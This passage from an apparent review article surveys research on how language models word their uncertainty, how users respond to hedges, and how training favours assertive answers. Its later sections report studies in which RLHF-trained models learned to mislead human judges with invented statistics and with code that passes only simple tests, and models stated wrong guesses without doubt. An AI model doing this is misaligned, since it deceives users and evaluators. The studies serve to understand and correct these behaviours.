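
A model could also choose the wrong words for a probability it has been given. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested this step separately. They gave nine models 100 estimates of the chance of an event, such as a flood or a patient having cancer. The models chose one of seven terms for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another term for how certain the estimates were.

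The main score measures whether a model uses stronger terms for higher numbers, with a penalty for leaving terms unused. On likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 and always chose the same term for the same estimates. The next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. GPT-5.4's terms also followed established guidelines on what such words should mean, with an average error of 8 percentage points. All nine models tended to overstate likelihood, but GPT-5.4 did so by only one point.

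None of the models scored above 0.40 on the certainty of the estimates, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly chose moderate terms such as "somewhat certain", however closely the estimates agreed. They did no better when given summary figures instead of 100 numbers, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble choosing the words.

The test probably exaggerates this failure. The researchers' settings imply that the estimates never had a standard deviation above about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" would rarely have been a sensible description. Yet models lose points for not using it. A model that ordered every case correctly using only two of the seven terms would lose 46% or 64% of its score, depending on which of the study's two penalties applied. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers measured certainty by the variance of the estimates,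 a more familiar measure of spread.

The likelihood result suggests that GPT-5.4 has the vocabulary to hedge well. But the study did not test whether the model can judge if its own answer is right, which is harder than putting a supplied probability into words.

### What newer models' wording reveals about accuracy

Tao and colleagues measured how well the wording of more recent models matched their accuracy. The figures below are for SimpleQA. Lower calibration error and higher separation (AUROC) are better.

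| Model | Calibration error, no instruction | Calibration error, told to hedge | Separation, no instruction | Separation, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

GPT-5's wording did not indicate which of its answers were right, and instructing it to hedge made almost no difference. The same instruction cut Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error by almost two thirds, and its wording then indicated fairly well which answers were right. GPT-5's wording also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than that of GPT-5 mini, a smaller and less capable model, so better general ability doesn't guarantee better hedging. In a separate comparison, GPT-5's wording matched its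 accuracy substantially better when it produced about 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering than when it produced none.

Calibration error depends heavily on how hard the questions are, because a model that states everything plainly will have a much higher error on questions it mostly gets wrong. Without an instruction, GPT-5 mini's error was 0.48 on SimpleQA, where it answered about 20% of questions correctly, but 0.25 on easier questions, where it answered nearly 60% correctly.

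Tao and colleagues left refusals out of the calibration error but counted them as zero confidence when measuring separation. A model can therefore improve its separation by declining questions it would have got wrong, without hedging any better. This may be why GPT-5 mini did so well on separation for SimpleQA but scored only 0.54 on the easier questions. In Yona and colleagues' earlier test, telling models to hedge raised the share of questions they declined from 1% to 10%, and the faithfulness scores excluded those questions. Neither set of results shows how many of the declined questions the models could have answered correctly.

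These results for GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick are consistent with the older finding that models rarely signal doubt unprompted. The older finding that a simple instruction helps little fits GPT-5 but not Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison is loose because the older studies measured faithfulness and this one measured accuracy.

These studies don't show how often models released in 2026 state wrong answers without hedging in ordinary use. Liu and Cohan told Gemini 3.1 Pro to hedge, and GPT-5.4 only put supplied probabilities into words. None of the studies used a 2026 model to repeat Ghafouri and colleagues' comparison of assertiveness and stated certainty. Since a one-sentence instruction made such a difference to Claude Sonnet 4, a developer would need to test a model with the instructions it will have in the finished product.

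## When does a hedge help the user?

A hedge makes people less likely to accept an answer, so it helps them when the answer is wrong and does some harm when it is right. Whether a model's hedges do more good than harm depends largely on how often it hedges wrong answers compared with right ones.

### The costs and benefits of hedging

The balance depends on six quantities:

- p, the share of answers that are right
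- h, the hit rate, which is the share of wrong answers that carry a hedge
- f, the false-alarm rate, which is the share of right answers that carry a hedge
- d, the drop in acceptance that a hedge causes
- V, what the user loses by not accepting a right answer
- H, the harm she suffers by accepting a wrong one

Net benefit per answer = (1 − p) × h × d × H − p × f × d × V

The first half of the formula is the harm that hedges prevent, and the second half is the value they throw away. If a hedge lowers acceptance equally for right and wrong answers, d affects the size of the result but not whether it is positive. Hedges then help if:

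h ÷ f > [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (V ÷ H)

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right. It hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. A hedge makes users 30 percentage points less likely to accept an answer, and accepting a wrong answer does twice as much harm as accepting a right one does good (V = 1, H = 2).

Harm prevented: 20 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 2 = 7.2

Value lost: 80 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 1 = 4.8

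The hedges help. Now suppose the model improves to 90 right answers but hedges in the same way.

Harm prevented: 10 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 2 = 3.6

Value lost: 90 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 1 = 5.4

The hedges now do more harm than good, because fewer of them are attached to wrong answers and more to right ones. A more accurate model therefore needs better-placed hedges. Hedging helps overall only if the share of hedged answers that are wrong exceeds V ÷ (V + H), which is one third here. That share was 12 out of 28 (43%) for the weaker model and 6 out of 24 (25%) for the better one.

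Randomly placed hedges, such as those in Kim and colleagues' experiment, are as likely to appear on correct answers as on wrong ones, so they help only when errors are common or very harmful.

### Hedges on errors and hedges from the model's own uncertainty

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared ideally placed hedges with hedges that a model could place itself. In the paper's puzzle task, a person (the Helper) sees a target pattern and tells an AI Worker which pieces to place. The Worker can't see the target, only 24 pieces, some of which are very similar. "Place the pink spiral piece" is ambiguous if the Worker has two pink spirals.

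The researchers showed recorded exchanges to 210 people, who took the Helper's position and judged whether the Worker had chosen the right piece. Participants could accept the placement, ask for a change, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Each person belonged to one of five groups, which all judged the same recorded placements. One group read the Worker's original messages, and another also read a precise description of each piece placed. Two more groups read the descriptions with some of them hedged. For one of these groups, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to hedge about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. For the other, they added hedges where the model's uncertainty was high. The last group read the original messages and could also see the Worker's board.

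| | Original message | Description | Description, hedges on errors | Description, hedges from model's uncertainty | Board visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right placements | 79.0% | 78.6% | 73.7% | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| Accepted wrong placements | 78.3% | 57.1% | 36.4% | 50.2% | 30.1% |
| How confident the Worker sounded (0–100) | 85.5 | 85.7 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 83.3 |

People who read only the original messages couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. The descriptions helped considerably because people could compare the piece described with the piece requested, and they didn't make the Worker sound less confident. Adding hedges to errors cut acceptance of wrong placements by another 20.7 points, which was only just significant (p = 0.049). Acceptance of right placements also fell, but not significantly.

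The evidence for these ideal hedges was weaker on other measures. Compared with descriptions alone, they did not significantly widen the gap between people's ratings of right and wrong placements. They did widen the gap in acceptance between right and wrong placements, but this result was significant under only the less strict of two corrections for multiple tests. People who saw ideal hedges made decisions about as good as those of people who could see the board. The differences were not significant, but with about 42 people per group, the experiment could have missed moderate ones.

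To place the other hedges, Poelitz and colleagues asked the model separately for a probability for each of the 24 pieces. They added a hedge when these probabilities were spread widely enough, as measured by their entropy, which is low when the model favours one piece and high when it favours none. The hedges fell on 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones. A 69% share of errors sounds good, but about 64% of all placements in these puzzles were wrong. If the rated placements had the same error rate:

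h ÷ f = (29 ÷ 13) ÷ (63.6 ÷ 36.4) ≈ 1.3

Wrong placements were thus only slightly more likely to be hedged than right ones. The next table shows how acceptance changed for each kind of placement. The first figure in each pair is for people who saw the same placements with descriptions but no hedges.

| Placement | Hedges on errors | Hedges from model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and hedged | 59% → 34%* | 57% → 41% |
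| Wrong but not hedged | 51% → 37% | 56% → 62% |
| Right but hedged | None | 87% → 49% |
| Right and not hedged | 79% → 74% | 69% → 72% |

*Significant. The other changes were not significant, or the researchers did not test them separately.

The model's hedges lowered acceptance by 38 points on correct placements but by only 16 on wrong ones. If this difference is real, the formula is wrong to assume an equal drop, and false alarms do more harm than it implies. One possible reason for the difference is that the descriptions had already led people to reject many of the wrong placements. When a Helper correctly judges that the piece described matches her request, reading "I'm not sure" can change her mind. Acceptance of errors that the model failed to hedge rose slightly, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as reassurance. The ideal hedges did not have this effect, although they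 also missed about half of the errors.

The overall acceptance rates include all these effects. For every 100 placements, of which about 36 are right and 64 wrong, the changes compared with descriptions alone are:

Hedges on errors: 64 × 0.207 ≈ 13.2 fewer wrong placements accepted, and 36 × 0.049 ≈ 1.8 fewer right ones

Hedges from the model's uncertainty: 64 × 0.069 ≈ 4.4 fewer wrong placements accepted, and 36 × 0.185 ≈ 6.7 fewer right ones

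On these estimates, the model's hedges would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong placement did more than 1.5 times as much harm as accepting a right one did good. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good, but people who saw them did not make significantly different decisions from people who saw only descriptions. The drop in acceptance of right placements came closest to significance (p = 0.09). The model's hedges were, however, significantly worse than ideal ones at helping people tell right placements from wrong ones.

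The task was also unusually favourable to hedging, because most placements were wrong. For a chatbot that is right 90% of the time and places its hedges with the same ratio of 1.3, hedging would help the user only if accepting a wrong answer did about seven times as much harm as accepting a right answer did good (9 ÷ 1.3). That would be true even if a hedge reduced acceptance of right and wrong answers equally.

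Newer models placed hedges somewhat better. In a separate analysis without participants, the researchers tested a rule that hedges a placement when the model's uncertainty is at or above its median. The last column below, calculated from the formula with equal drops, shows how harmful an error must be, relative to the value of a right answer, for hedging to be worthwhile.

| Model | Wrong placements | Wrong ones hedged | Right ones hedged | H ÷ V needed |
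|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 57% | 46% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 42% | 57% | 46% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33% | 68% | 41% | 1.2 |

GPT-5.5's uncertainty was the best guide to its errors, but because it made fewer of them, its hedges need higher stakes to be worthwhile.

Similar-looking pieces help explain why the models' uncertainty was a weak guide. When the researchers added look-alikes to the board, accuracy fell sharply but uncertainty hardly rose, because the models often moved their confidence to one wrong look-alike instead of spreading it over several. So a hedge based on that uncertainty will be missing when a Helper most needs it.

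Participants judged recorded exchanges, so their decisions had no consequences and they never saw how the Worker would have responded to a question. In a live task, a false alarm might add only one message.

### The gap between what models know and what people think they know

Models often have usable information about their errors that doesn't reach the reader. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of it is lost. They showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 (a Google model) or a version of GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. For comparison, the researchers calculated the model's internal confidence from its token probabilities, which participants never saw.

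The calibration gap is how much better a model's internal confidence matches its accuracy than people's estimates do. With ordinary explanations, this gap was large, and people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The discrimination gap is the corresponding difference in how well models and people separate right answers from wrong ones. On the AUROC scale, where guessing scores 0.5, the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people scored about 0.6.

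In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and began with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Less certain wording strongly lowered people's confidence, so they understood the hedges. Longer explanations raised their confidence without helping them spot errors. Discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", which is probably not a real difference. A long justification after a hedge could therefore cancel part of the hedge's effect.

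Steyvers and colleagues had varied the wording of each answer across participants, regardless of the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of better-placed hedges, they kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match that confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. For all three models, both gaps were narrower in this subset than with ordinary explanations. The result is a simulation, because no participant used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Someone who did might learn to rely on the hedges more.

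Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers, but in the multiple-choice part, where they also chose an answer themselves, it did not make their choices more accurate. Rejecting a doubtful answer helps only if the user has a better one, and participants mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

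### Checking a hedged answer

Users without expert knowledge find a better answer mainly by checking the one they have. Checking also limits the harm of a hedge on a correct answer, because a user who checks the answer can still use it and loses only time.

The earlier model is right 90% of the time and hedges 24 answers in 100, of which 6 are wrong. A user who rejects every hedged answer avoids 6 × 2 = 12 units of harm but loses 18 right answers worth 1 unit each, for a net loss of 6. Suppose she instead checks every hedged answer, and each check takes 0.2 units of effort and always reveals the truth. She still avoids 12 units of harm but spends only 24 × 0.2 = 4.8 units of effort, for a net gain of 7.2.

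With these values, a check is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 0.2 ÷ 2, or 10%. The chance is 25% among hedged answers and about 5% (4 in 76) among unhedged ones, so she can use the hedges to decide which answers to check and which to skip. Fewer hedges will help in this way if checks take a lot of effort or are unreliable.

There is some direct evidence that hedges prompt users to check answers. First-person hedges did so in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and Sohn, Hong and Park's *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* reports a larger effect in a pilot with six people. Each answer came with a button that opened its source, which either supported the answer or had nothing to do with it. Participants opened the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that didn't. After opening it, they accepted 58% of answers with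 a supporting source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

The pilot is much too small to show whether hedges helped people choose better. Hedges lowered acceptance by 10 percentage points when the source was unrelated and by 7 when it matched. With 60 answers in each condition, that 3-point difference is about two answers. Sohn and colleagues also don't report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers. The averages imply that when people hadn't opened the source, they accepted almost all answers with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a matching one. They had no obvious way to tell the two apart without opening the source, so the figures need replication.

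Some ways of showing uncertainty can discourage checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or highlights on words the model had been unsure of. Everyone could follow the answer's links or search the web.

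| | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Final answer was right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

*Significantly different from the group that saw no uncertainty.

People who saw a diagram with scores for the model's reasoning steps clicked on links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without uncertainty information. They also searched the web less (24.7% against 34.2%). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. People who saw the diagram were still fairly selective about what they checked, searching about twice as often when the model was wrong as when it was right.

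None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The model's uncertainty estimates may have been too poor to help, and a search did not always settle such hard questions. One participant who described checking carefully got only half of the answers right. The displays also differed in appearance and in how they estimated uncertainty, so the results can't show that the level of detail alone caused the differences. In addition, the displays were scores and highlights rather than hedges in a sentence. Still, a developer who wants hedges to prompt checking needs to measure checking directly, because users may rely on a detailed account of uncertainty instead of checking.

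In ordinary use, people visibly check hedged answers only slightly more than unhedged ones. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers from two collections of real conversations, using a language model to classify the user's next message after each answer. When an answer contained something checkable and the user engaged with it, 28.7% of replies asked for support ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer, while in the rest the user went on without doing either.

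After answers with uncertain wording, the ratio of requests for support to acceptances was 1.10 times as high as after other answers, adjusting for topic, model and answer length. For example, if users asked for support for 10 ordinary answers for every 70 they accepted, they would do so for 11 hedged answers for every 70 they accepted. The ratio of disputes to acceptances was 1.04 times as high. In conversations about technical help, uncertain wording was associated with more requests for support (1.08) but fewer disputes (0.86), perhaps because users treated the hedge as a reason to investigate.

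These are associations, and models may hedge more on answers that users would have questioned anyway. The records don't show whether users clicked on a link or searched elsewhere, so some who seemed to accept an answer may have checked it without saying so. Many may have had little to check it against. Nearly 32% of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written-out web address, though the records may have lost some sources. Suggestions that the user verify something were associated with more questioning than hedges were (1.23 for requests and 1.24 for disputes). A hedge may therefore help more if it comes with a practical way to check the answer, but only an experiment could confirm this.

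### Whether constant hedging teaches users to ignore it

A common objection to hedging is that people stop noticing a warning they see all the time. *The Scenic Route to Deception* (2026), which recommends hedged directions for navigation assistants, acknowledges that repeated warnings risk fatigue and that pervasive hedging may erode trust in reliable answers. Fatigue would lead users to rely on the model too much, whereas lost trust would lead them to rely on it too little.

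The formula gives one reason to expect users to ignore constant hedges. A model that hedges every answer has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, because it hedges all its wrong answers and all its correct ones. Its hedges are therefore as uninformative as a boilerplate disclaimer. It makes sense for users to ignore them, and the remedy is to hedge the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Habituation in the stricter sense would mean that users stop attending to hedges that are still informative.

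Most of the evidence on whether people stop noticing repeated hedges comes from other kinds of warning. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of a browser tool that warns chatbot users about risks, cites earlier research in which people paid less and less attention to repeated computer security warnings and followed them less often. It calls for longer trials to test whether people keep noticing useful warnings once the tool is no longer new.

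Todkar (2026) claims in *The Transparency Trap* to have more direct evidence that people overlook AI disclaimers, from a survey of 52 people who each rated about ten short passages. The survey didn't test whether reactions changed with repeated exposure, and the disclaimer's position had no significant effect. For passages about AI, people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.11 out of 5 when it was at the top and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, so the question can't have measured the influence of disclaimers very well.

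People can learn how to interpret an AI's stated confidence if they find out whether each answer was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people predict over 50 rounds whether an AI's answer was right, using only its stated confidence percentage, and told them the correct outcome after each round. With an overconfident AI, participants judged 62% of its wrong answers to be right in the first ten rounds, but 19% in the last ten. With an underconfident AI, which resembles a model that hedges too much, the accuracy of participants' predictions rose from 62% to 88% as they learned that its low-confidence answers were often right.

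Participants had more trouble when the AI was right more often at low reported confidence than at high. Their accuracy still rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% failed to learn the pattern well, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Users would therefore find it harder to get used to a model that hedges mostly when it is right than to one that hedges too much.

These conditions were far better for learning than ordinary use. An ideal observer could have used the percentages to tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time, and feedback was immediate. A chatbot's "probably" is a weaker signal, and its users seldom learn whether the answer was right. They could easily grow tired of hedges without learning which ones deserved attention.

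None of these studies tracked how people responded to a chatbot's hedges over weeks of normal use. A good test would have to vary how often a model hedges but not how informative its hedges are. One group could use a model that hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, and a second group could use a model that hedges 30% and 10%. A hedged answer would be equally likely to be wrong in both groups, so if the first group came to check a smaller share of its hedged answers, the frequency of hedging alone would be the likely cause.

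## How does training produce a posture nobody chose?

Training can make a model assertive even if its developer never chose that. If the raters who compare answers during preference training overlook errors in assertive answers or mark answers down for hedging, the reward model can learn that preference and pass it on to the finished model. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" also encourage assertive answers. Most of the evidence about raters and reward models dates from 2023 and 2024, so it is more useful for understanding how the posture arose than for measuring current models.

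### What raters miss

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone hides errors from raters. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some answers, the models had a hidden instruction to respond either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". For others, they had no such instruction. One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and another rated its overall quality.

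The crowdworkers' marks alone couldn't show whether assertive answers contained fewer errors or just made them harder to spot, so the researchers checked 300 of the examples themselves. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

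The researchers found errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported errors less than a third as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported about one error for every 11 the researchers found in assertive answers, compared with more than one for every two in cautious answers.

The crowdworkers probably had too little time to check the answers properly. They were asked to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and typically more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. At that speed, people have to go partly by impression, and a bad impression in one respect can affect their judgement in another. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question, the crowdworkers rightly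 marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although the mismatch didn't make its facts any less accurate.

The researchers were testing their own hypothesis, so their ratings are not a neutral standard, as they acknowledge. Their instructions also changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Refusals rose from 3.5% without an instruction to 24% with the cautious one. When Cohere's Command 52B model was given the cautious instruction and asked how to make sloe gin, it replied that it didn't know much about it and explained ordinary gin instead.

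Cautious answers received the lowest quality ratings, and rated quality correlated at 0.68 with perceived assertiveness. But a rater who wanted sloe gin had good reason to mark that answer down regardless of its tone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that raters miss errors in assertive text, but weaker evidence that they prefer assertive wording for its own sake.

### A small preference and a large penalty

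Zhou and colleagues looked for the point in training where models become assertive. They first gave nine chat models from 2023 284 multiple-choice questions. Most of their prompts asked the models to express their certainty, explain their reasoning or both. With these prompts, 20% of answers contained strengtheners and 14% contained hedges. Answers with strengtheners were right only 53% of the time. Answers with hedges were right 32% of the time, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

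They then compared three versions of GPT-3 from successive stages of training. The base model and the version fine-tuned on example responses used hedges more often than strengtheners. The version that had also gone through preference training used strengtheners more often. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions, although that comparison can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the earlier fine-tuning.

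The next step was to examine a reward model. Zhou and colleagues gave an open model from the OpenAssistant project questions such as "What is the capital of X?", with responses that used 30 common phrases. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers through a rule that turns a difference in scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer:

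Probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Applied to the average scores, the rule gives:

Plain statement over hedge: a gap of 5.89, or 99.7%

Strengthener over hedge: a gap of 2.68, or 94%

Plain statement over strengthener: a gap of 3.21, or 96%

These percentages are only a rough guide, because averages hide differences between phrases. A mild hedge, for example, may score better than an awkward strengthener. The percentages also come from a single reward model and one type of question. The paper describes the responses as markers such as "I think it's", and it doesn't make clear whether the name of a capital followed.

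The choices this reward model learned from were far less one-sided. In its four training datasets, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. With equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, this means raters chose about 47% of the hedged texts. Strengtheners were also slightly less common in chosen texts (2.72%) than in rejected ones (2.95%). In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty. This would help explain why chat models mostly make plain statements instead of adding words like "definitely".

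Some of the raters' preference may have been justified, since hedges could appear more often in weaker answers. The reward model's much larger penalty is harder to explain. It may have exaggerated a slight pattern in its data. The test responses were also shorter than the texts in that data, so a hedge that would be a minor feature of a long summary made up most of a response such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

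Even a small penalty for expressing doubt could have a large effect in training. Reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the score, and a model can drop "I'm not sure" from almost any answer without knowing more about the subject, which is usually much easier than finding the correct answer.

### Rewards for claiming to be sure

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how reward models respond to numerical confidence. The researchers took good and bad answers from a standard test set and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2". When two copies of an answer differed only in this number, the reward models consistently scored the copy with higher confidence above the other, whether the answer was good or bad. When good answers had low numbers and bad answers had high ones, the models scored the bad answers higher much more often than before.

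PPO-M is one of two remedies proposed for use with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. It gives the reward model extra training on copies of the same answer with different confidence scores. The reward model learns to score the high-confidence copy higher if raters preferred the original answer, and the low-confidence copy higher if they rejected it.

The other remedy, PPO-C, keeps the reward model as it is and adjusts its scores:

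Adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, the average is a running average of recent scores, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. If the average is 1, an answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 4.6 at 90% confidence and 1.4 at 10%. An answer that scores −1 gets −2.6 at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 10%. Claiming high confidence therefore increases the reward only when the answer scores above average.

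The next table shows results for Llama 3 8B on two question sets, SciQ (science) and CommonsenseQA. Separation is the AUROC of the model's stated confidence (0.5 is chance).

| Training | SciQ: calibration error | SciQ: separation | CommonsenseQA: calibration error | CommonsenseQA: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
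| Ordinary PPO with requests for confidence | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The third and fourth rows are the best evidence that a reward model's bias reaches the language model. Training for both versions included requests to state their confidence, but PPO-M used the corrected reward model. With the ordinary reward model, the language model's stated confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

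Ordinary PPO had a less consistent effect. Leng and colleagues report lower calibration error after training in nine of 12 comparisons for Llama 3 8B, although they write that PPO worsened calibration. Better accuracy explains much of the improvement. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy with step-by-step reasoning rose from 55% to 74%, while calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Both before and after training, the calibration error was close to the share of wrong answers, as it would be if the model claimed near-certainty every time. Preference training apparently improved the model's accuracy without making it express more doubt.

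The two remedies reduced calibration error without improving separation on the question sets in the table, although separation improved on some others. The models seem to have learned more about lowering their stated confidence overall than about which answers to doubt. Both methods also use the reward model's preferences as a measure of quality, so they don't need known correct answers. If raters preferred a wrong answer because it sounded authoritative, either method could teach the model to claim high confidence in it.

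### More approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when training rewards answers that look right to people. They trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

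The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 students with Python experience had 10 minutes to judge each program.

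| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, people misjudged 58.5% of the reading answers after training, which is worse than tossing a coin. They weren't making less effort, since they still used the full three minutes for reading answers and spent slightly longer on the programs than they had before.

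The trained models misled people through content as well as manner. Their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and sometimes included invented statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests the students wrote. These results show that training can teach models to exploit the limits of what people notice, and an assertive tone is one way to do that. However, Wen and colleagues did not measure hedging, so their results don't show that the models became more assertive.

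When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more right answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. So the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seems to have caused the problem. The results may not carry over to larger models or to experts with unlimited time, but many chatbot users will spend less than three minutes checking an answer.

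### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Better raters would not remove every incentive to state a guess as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary test scoring creates such an incentive even when the grader never makes a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a guess has probability p of being right, the expected scores are:

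Guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

Guessing scores better than not answering whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday still has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the date.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first admits when it doesn't know and scores 60. The second guesses instead, and on average gets 70 right and 30 wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks the second model higher, so a developer who wants to climb it has a reason to train models to guess.

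Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement suggests low internal confidence, but none of the answers expressed any doubt.

According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), widely cited benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench give no credit for expressing uncertainty. The paper repeats the argument about guessing but doesn't test it.

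The test-scoring argument explains why models guess, but it explains less well why they don't hedge. If a grader looks only at the date, "probably 30 September" earns as much as "30 September". Training only for such tests would not discourage "probably", although it would discourage "sometime in autumn", which is too vague to count as correct. Preference training could discourage "probably" if the reward model penalises hedges. Because test scoring also discourages "I don't know", the model would then state its guess plainly.

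*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a standard reward for short answers that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an expression of uncertainty. The researchers changed the reward so that expressing uncertainty also earned one point. Before this training, Qwen3-8B rarely declined a question. Afterwards, it declined 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

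If the model had originally attempted every question, the results for 100 questions would be approximately:

Before: 22 right, 78 wrong

After: 18 right, 27 wrong, 55 declined

The model thus lost about four right answers but avoided about 51 wrong ones. It had enough information to decline selectively, but its earlier training had apparently offered little reward for doing so. This supports Kalai and colleagues' account more directly than their own example does, because here the researchers changed the reward and the model's behaviour changed with it.

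### Whether models are indifferent to truth

*The Polite Liar* explains this posture using philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar has to care what is true to hide it, whereas a bullshitter cares only about making an impression. The essay argues that preference training makes language models similarly indifferent to truth, though it doesn't assume they have intentions. According to the essay, raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, so truth "carries no gradient" in training, meaning that a model's score doesn't improve when its answers become more accurate. In one example, a model gives the exact time in Tokyo without access to a clock, then apologises when the user questions it.

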